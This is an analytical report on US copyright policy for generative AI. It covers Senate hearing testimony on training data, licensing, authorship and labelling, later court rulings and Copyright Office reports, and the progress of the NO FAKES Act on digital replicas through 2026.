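Harleston gave the best reason for disclosure when he described a "Catch-22" in which owners could not sue without evidence that a developer had used their registered works, but could not get that evidence without suing. Sag proposed a compromise in which developers relying on fair use would record every copyrighted work they collected, including those they later left out of training. They could keep the full list private if they gave individuals an easy way to check for their own work. This would solve most of Harleston's problem without giving competitors the full list. Sag also advised Tillis not to write "ingest" into a law, because companies would reply that their models don't ingest anything.

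Tillis asked Brooks and Sag whether training could still be fair use if, after the Warhol decision, it was not transformative. Brooks declined to comment because of the litigation and restated Stability AI's belief that training is transformative, a statement that appears in five of his answers. When Tillis asked whether the company had sought licences, Brooks gave the same statement and did not answer yes or no.

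Sag called the supposition far-fetched but went through the four fair use factors anyway. He wrote that fair use would fail if outputs closely resembled the training works. He also thought that obtaining works unlawfully, ignoring robots.txt or breaking a website's terms of use might count against a developer in court. Courts would soon take up the question of unlawfully obtained works.

Tillis also asked whether companies would move on to private files in services such as Google Drive and Dropbox. Sag thought scraping them without permission would almost certainly break anti-hacking laws. But a storage company might use its own customers' files if its terms of service allowed it, and he suggested that Congress consider more protection.

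### Whether licensing can work at this scale

Brooks told the hearing he doubted that generative AI would have been possible without fair use, given the billions of images involved. Adobe, however, had a working image generator, Firefly, and had trained its first version on licensed pictures from its Adobe Stock collection, openly licensed material and works whose copyright had expired. Rao said that the smaller dataset required extra engineering. An early test of the word "lawyer" produced only white men, so Adobe tested hundreds of prompts and used filters or more varied data to correct the results.

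Ortiz objected that Adobe had never let its stock contributors opt in to training or opt out of it, and that the collection might include AI-generated images based on her own work. Bloomberg supported the second point in April 2024, reporting in *Adobe's "Ethical" Firefly AI Was Trained on Midjourney Images* that about 5 percent of Firefly's training images were AI-generated, some of them by Midjourney, one of the companies Ortiz was suing. Adobe had licensed those images from the people who uploaded them, not from the artists whose work had been used to train Midjourney.

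In a written question to Adobe, Tillis called the company's approach "opt-in" and asked whether it put Adobe at a disadvantage. Rao did not answer directly, but described the extra work the approach involved and urged the government to support access to data where licensed material was scarce. His "Do Not Train" tag was an opt-out, so Adobe was not asking Congress to make its competitors get permission first.

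Harleston pointed to the music industry, where licensed streaming services take in millions of songs a week even though a song usually involves two copyrights, one in the composition and one in the recording. An artist who wants to use a sample normally gets permission from both owners, and either can refuse. He mentioned that the Beatles had stayed off streaming services for years, a choice they would not have had under a system that guaranteed payment but did not require consent.

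Music is unusually easy to license, however, because its companies have standard codes that identify recordings and compositions, and firms like Universal can license enormous catalogues at once. Nothing comparable exists for most pictures on the web. Sag added that nobody has an easy way to measure how much one work contributes to a model. If Stability AI had divided $100 million equally among 2 billion images, the payment would have been five cents per image. Sag expected voluntary licensing to grow, but mainly through deals with media companies and photo agencies, which would not necessarily help someone like Ortiz.

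Large developers have also had their own reasons not to license copyrighted works. *Written Answers to Questions for the Record* (Pritt, 2025) responds to a question from Senator Amy Klobuchar, who cited court filings about Meta's talks with several companies over books and research papers. Meta had decided against licensing because it would be "unreasonably expensive" and "incredibly slow". This is evidence that licensing was inconvenient, but not that it was impossible.

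In October 2025, Universal and Stability AI, which both had employees testify at the July 2023 hearing, announced that they would work together on professional music tools using what they called responsibly trained AI.

### What the courts and the Copyright Office decided

The Copyright Office published its report on training in May 2025, as the third part of *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*. It concluded that some training would be fair use and some would not. The office rejected Sag's view that training is non-expressive, because a language model learns how authors choose and arrange their words. It also accepted that large numbers of AI-generated works could harm the market for the originals even if none of them copied anything. It agreed with Ortiz on consent, finding that a general opt-out did not fit a law that normally requires permission first. But it recommended letting licensing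 develop without government intervention for now.

Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled the next month. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), Judge William Alsup held that training on books was highly transformative and fair. He gave little weight to the competition authors might face, comparing it to the competition that results from teaching schoolchildren to write well. But he ruled that Anthropic had no fair use defence for keeping a permanent library of pirated books. The company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. Sag had been right that training could be fair and that the source of the copies could matter. The settlement resolved claims over piracy, so it can't be used to work out what a licence to train would cost.

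Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the comparison with schoolchildren in *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), decided two days after Alsup's ruling, because a single company can use a model to produce far more competing works than a class of pupils could. He thought such market harm would often defeat fair use, which is close to what Blackburn had suggested. Meta still won because the 13 authors suing it had offered no meaningful evidence of this harm. Both judges agreed with Sag that authors cannot establish market harm merely by pointing to the fee they would have charged for training, since that assumes they were entitled to one.

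In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* (2025), Judge Stephanos Bibas had already ruled in Delaware that Ross's copying of legal summaries to build a competing research tool was not fair use. The tool was not generative AI, but the ruling is a problem for Sag's argument that potential replacement doesn't matter. Ross appealed to the Third Circuit.

In October 2023, Judge William Orrick dismissed Ortiz's copyright claim because she had not registered her works. Two months earlier, she had asked Tillis for a law that would let artists sue as long as they registered before trial. After the plaintiffs revised their complaint, Orrick allowed the main infringement claims to go forward in August 2024. Neither decision settled whether Stability AI's training was fair use.

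Congress was slower than the courts. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened a July 2025 hearing of another Senate Judiciary subcommittee by saying it was about "the largest intellectual property theft in American history". That month he and Blumenthal introduced a bill that would let people sue when their works are used without their consent, as Ortiz had requested. Another bill, from Senator Peter Welch of Vermont, would help copyright owners subpoena training records, which would get around the Catch-22 Harleston had described.

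Neither bill had become law by 12 May 2026, when Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, appeared at a subcommittee oversight hearing chaired by Tillis. *Can Congress Fill the Cox v. Sony-Sized Hole in Copyright Law?* (Donaldson, 2026) describes the hearing. President Trump had fired Perlmutter a year earlier, the day after her office released its report on AI training, and a federal appeals court had reinstated her. Legis1, a site that covers Congress, reported that the administration still believed training on copyrighted works did not violate copyright law.

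## Authorship, labelling and imitation of real people

Coons opened the July 2023 hearing by playing a song called "AI, AI", set to the tune of "New York, New York". ChatGPT wrote the lyrics, and another AI tool performed them in an imitation of Frank Sinatra's voice. Coons had permission from the rights holders. His staff had also made a duet between him and Sinatra, but he did not play it because his own voice had come out flat.

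The song raises three separate questions about whether anyone owns the copyright in it, whether Coons had to tell listeners that AI had made it, and whether Sinatra's heirs could have stopped him from imitating the voice if he had not asked permission. Labelling the song would not give Coons a copyright, for example, and a copyright in the lyrics would not give him any right to the voice.

### The human author

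American copyright protects only what a human has authored. Sag explained the rule through *Burrow-Giles Lithographic v. Sarony* (1884), a Supreme Court case about a photograph of Oscar Wilde. A company that had copied the picture argued that photographs have no author because a camera only records what is in front of it. The Court held that the photographer, Napoleon Sarony, was the author because he had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and arranged the light, and the picture expressed his own mental conception.

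Sag argued that an AI can't be an author because it has no conception to express, but that a person using AI can be one if the finished work reflects that person's conception in enough detail. In his written answers, he contrasted prompts with sheet music. A composer has a specific piece in mind and the performers stay close to it, while someone typing a prompt into an image generator often has no particular picture in mind. A haiku used as a prompt could therefore have a copyright as a poem, although the picture it produced would have none. But he thought very detailed prompts could make the user an author, and that refining prompts and choosing between outputs should also count towards authorship.

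In March 2023 the Copyright Office issued guidance telling applicants to disclose AI-generated material when they register a work. Coons asked Harleston about the guidance, and Harleston thought the office had done a pretty good job. He gave the example of a human artist's song with one AI-generated part. The artist's copyright in the song would not cover that part, so another musician could sample it freely.

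In his answers to Tillis, Harleston (2023) wrote that replacing backing singers or studio musicians with AI would not be in Universal's interest, because the company could not get a copyright in what the AI contributed. This gives record companies a reason to keep hiring people, but the incentive is only as strong as the risk that others will copy the unprotected part. A musician who wants to sample that part cannot identify it from the finished recording alone.

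Coons had mentioned that the United Kingdom protects computer-generated works, but Sag advised against copying its law. Under the British statute, the author is whoever made "the arrangements necessary" for the work. For generative AI, that could mean the person who wrote the prompt, the people who trained the model, those who chose the data or those who supplied the computers. Abbott's plan to give patents to the AI's owner had a similar problem when the inventor was renting the system.

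The Copyright Office addressed authorship in January 2025, in the second part of *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*. It found that existing law was adequate and that prompts alone did not give users of the systems then available enough control to be authors of the output. One example was a generated picture of a cat in a robe, smoking a pipe and reading a newspaper. The prompt did not specify the cat's breed, pose or expression, or mention the human hand holding the newspaper. A user can still have a copyright in their own drawing if it remains visible in the output, in creative changes to the output, or in how they select and arrange AI-generated material.

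The office was stricter than Sag about refining prompts, which it compared to rolling the dice again. In 2023 it had refused to register an image that the artist, Jason Allen, said took at least 624 prompts. Its reasoning is persuasive for a user who keeps trying until something attractive appears, but less so for one who is working towards a definite picture. It also depends on how much control the software gives users, and the office said it might reach a different conclusion about later systems.

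Stephen Thaler, who had lost in *Thaler v. Vidal*, also brought the main copyright case. He tried to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture by another of his AI systems, and named the system as its only author. A federal judge in Washington ruled against him in August 2023, five weeks after the hearing. The appeals court agreed in March 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, because the Copyright Act is written throughout for human authors. For example, copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and heirs can inherit some of the rights.

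Thaler also argued that he was the author himself because he had built and used the system, but the judges would not consider this argument, which he had not properly raised with the Copyright Office. The case ended in March 2026, when the Supreme Court declined to hear it. It was easy to decide because Thaler had named no human author, and it did not settle how much a person has to contribute, which is what Allen and most other AI users need to know.

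### Tillis asks about labels

Near the end of the July hearing, Tillis cited a recent survey in which nearly 80 percent of consumers wanted explicit disclosure of AI use. He thought people had a natural bias towards rewarding human creators. While in Vilnius for the recent NATO summit, he had stayed at the Shakespeare Hotel, which names its rooms after "the greats", and he did not expect a hotel to name its rooms after great language models in 100 years' time. He then asked whether any witness disagreed that consumers should know when a machine had made a work, even one derived from licensed material, and whether there were technical issues he should look at.

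Nobody objected to the principle of labelling AI-generated work. Rao said that Adobe's Firefly already labelled its images as AI-generated by default. But he expected most images made in Photoshop to become part human and part AI, so a company would have to decide what it was disclosing. Adobe's content credentials, a record attached to the file, could show which parts were made with AI. He was not sure people would still care as much about who the artist was as about which parts were made with AI. Tillis said that was fair.

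Sag raised the case of someone who uses a chatbot to polish their own prose. He supported the spirit of a disclosure requirement but thought it would be hard to implement, and Tillis agreed.

Tillis did not name the survey at the hearing or when he repeated the figure in his written questions, so it is hard to know what the respondents had in mind. They might have wanted a label on a picture made entirely by AI but not on every photograph retouched with it.

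Sag's written answer was more useful than the survey because it connected the label with its purpose. If people want to know whether to admire something as creative work, it needs a label only when AI did most of it, but if they want to avoid being fooled, even a small manipulation matters. His example was a news report showing the Pope in a white puffy jacket, where it matters that the picture is fake, whatever tool produced it. Harleston wanted labels on works "substantially generated" by AI. That threshold would suit the first purpose but could miss a real photograph with one misleading change.

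Some labelling laws existed by 2026, but most were narrow. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) lists a New York law, in force since June, that requires advertisements to disclose AI-generated performers. California's AI Transparency Act, which lawmakers set to start in August 2026, requires large providers to put hidden markers in AI-generated images, video and audio, but not in text. The European Union's AI Act exempts AI that only assists with standard editing and allows a less intrusive notice for artistic works. These rules therefore largely do not cover Sag's difficult case of the edited essay. Congress has not passed a general labelling requirement.

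### Likeness, voice and style

Klobuchar told the hearing that a label wouldn't help an artist or a political candidate if everyone believed the imitation and learned only at the end that AI had generated it. She thought Congress would have to look at banning some of this material.

Copyright protects a recording but not the singer's voice, so it doesn't prevent a new recording by someone who sounds the same. The best-known example in 2023 was "Heart on My Sleeve", an AI-generated song imitating Drake and The Weeknd. Universal got Apple Music and Spotify to remove it by making copyright claims, according to Right of Publicity Roadmap's *Federal Right of Publicity Takes Center Stage in Senate Hearing on AI*. Harleston told Klobuchar that Congress could help platforms take down deepfakes by giving them "a hook beyond copyright".

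He meant a federal right of publicity, which would let people control the use of their name, image, likeness or voice. Some states already recognized this right. For example, in *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), a federal appeals court applying California law let Bette Midler sue over a car advertisement that used a hired sound-alike. But Klobuchar said only about half the states had such laws, and Harleston complained they were inconsistent.

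At the hearing, Coons, Blackburn and Klobuchar all asked about this right. Crowell & Moring's *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Intellectual Property Hearing on Artificial Intelligence* also lists Tillis, but the official transcript does not record him raising it. In one of his 18 written questions to Harleston, Tillis asked whether Congress needed to protect a person's voice from exploitation by generative AI. In another, he asked how training an AI to sing in an artist's voice differed from a person imitating the artist. Harleston answered that an AI can produce an unlimited number of recordings, all competing with the real singer. That explains why AI could do more harm, although Midler's case shows that a human imitator can do enough to justify a lawsuit.

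Ortiz testified that users had put the name of the Polish artist Greg Rutkowski, which is garbled in the transcript, into prompts over 400,000 times. They generally wanted pictures that looked like his paintings, not pictures of him. Brooks supported clear rules against using a person's likeness to imply an endorsement, and thought legislation might make sense, especially for voices. He wanted to leave people free to experiment with style, though he admitted that the line was not easy to draw.

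Rao disagreed about style. He proposed a Federal Anti-Impersonation Right (FAIR), which would let artists act against someone who intentionally impersonated their style or likeness for commercial gain. Sag joined the discussion because he was alarmed that it had focused on famous people.

| | Harleston | Rao | Sag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs protection? | Emphasized artists | Everyone | Everyone, famous or not |
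| What would the right cover? | Name, image, likeness and voice | Likeness and style | Name, image and likeness, including voice |
| Is intent necessary? | Welcomed a knowledge test for streaming platforms | Yes | Did not say |
| What could a victim get? | A right to sue, even without commercial harm | A right to sue, with the test left to Congress | Court orders and compensation for actual losses |

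Rao's intent requirement would protect a painter who happened to work in a similar style. It could also excuse someone who spread a convincing fake without trying to profit from it. Harleston described deepfakes that made artists appear to sing words they would never have said. Such a fake can ruin a reputation even if nobody profits from it.

Coons thought the core issue was the remedy. Sag favoured injunctions, or court orders to stop, and said they might require companies to retrain their models. He opposed statutory damages, which are sums set by law that a victim can claim without proving a loss, because he thought they would be a "honeypot for opportunistic lawyers". That risk is real, but his position is hard to reconcile with his concern for ordinary people. An anonymous law professor, to use his own example, might be badly hurt by a deepfake but, unlike a famous singer with lost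 sales, have no financial loss to prove. Few lawyers would take that case without statutory damages.

### The NO FAKES Act

In October 2023, three months after the hearing, Tillis joined Coons, Blackburn and Klobuchar in publishing a draft of the NO FAKES Act. It would give each person a federal right over digital replicas, which are realistic computer-made imitations of their voice or appearance. The draft covered everyone, as Sag and Rao had urged, and left out style, as Brooks preferred. It included the right to sue that Harleston had requested for victims and, against Sag's advice, provided for statutory damages of $5,000 per violation. A disclaimer that the replica was unauthorized would not be a defence, which was consistent with Klobuchar's point about labels.

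The subcommittee held a hearing on the draft in April 2024. Tech Policy Press' *US Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing on the NO FAKES Act* lists the singer FKA Twigs and the head of Warner Music among the witnesses. In a written follow-up, Tillis called the draft a strict liability bill, meaning that someone could be liable without knowing they had done anything wrong. He asked whether it needed a notice-and-takedown provision, under which a platform removes material after a complaint. Davies (2024), answering for the streaming companies' trade association, warned that broad liability could punish good actors along with bad ones, since even the best can't know every detail of who holds which rights.

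When the four senators introduced the bill in July 2024, it had a notice-and-takedown process and required knowledge for liability. The Copyright Office published the first part of its AI report the same day. It recommended a federal law on digital replicas that would cover everyone but not protect artistic style. It also favoured statutory damages so that people without valuable careers could afford to sue, which is the better answer to the problem Sag had raised.

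The senators reintroduced the NO FAKES Act in April 2025, with Tillis still a sponsor, according to Senator Klobuchar's office (*Klobuchar, Coons, Blackburn and Colleagues Reintroduce Bipartisan NO FAKES Act*). They introduced a revised version on 20 May 2026, and the full Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June. IPWatchdog's *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* (2026) again lists Tillis among the sponsors.

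The 2026 bill still gives the right to every individual, as Donaldson explained in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice* (2026). Platforms would be liable for hosting a replica if they knew that the person had not consented, according to S&P Global (2026). This resembles the "knowing and willingness standard" that Blackburn suggested to Harleston for streaming services in 2023. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports that platforms would also have to remove deepfake images that the person shown had not licensed. Hollywood, the recording industry and major technology firms support the bill.

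The bill's critics mostly worry about speech. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Trendacosta (2026) argued in *Tell Congress* that the bill would add another layer of internet censorship instead of addressing the real harms to privacy. Three Republicans on the committee, Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt, raised First Amendment concerns but allowed it to advance, according to Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*. Padilla commented on the obligations it would place on platforms.

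The bill exempts some replicas to protect free speech, and earlier versions named news, satire and parody. Those exemptions would help a comedian in court, but they would help less when a platform had to decide quickly on a complaint, because leaving up an unlawful fake could cost it far more than removing a lawful joke. To answer the critics fully, the sponsors would have to reduce that difference, which would make it harder for victims to get unlawful fakes removed.

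On 30 September 2026, Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that Cruz blocked it. He asked whether the bill might catch satire from sites like The Onion or the AI-generated images that President Trump shares. Coons called the bill "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". Cruz said he was happy to work on it with Blackburn, but they have little time because it faces the same January 2027 deadline as Tillis's patent eligibility bill.
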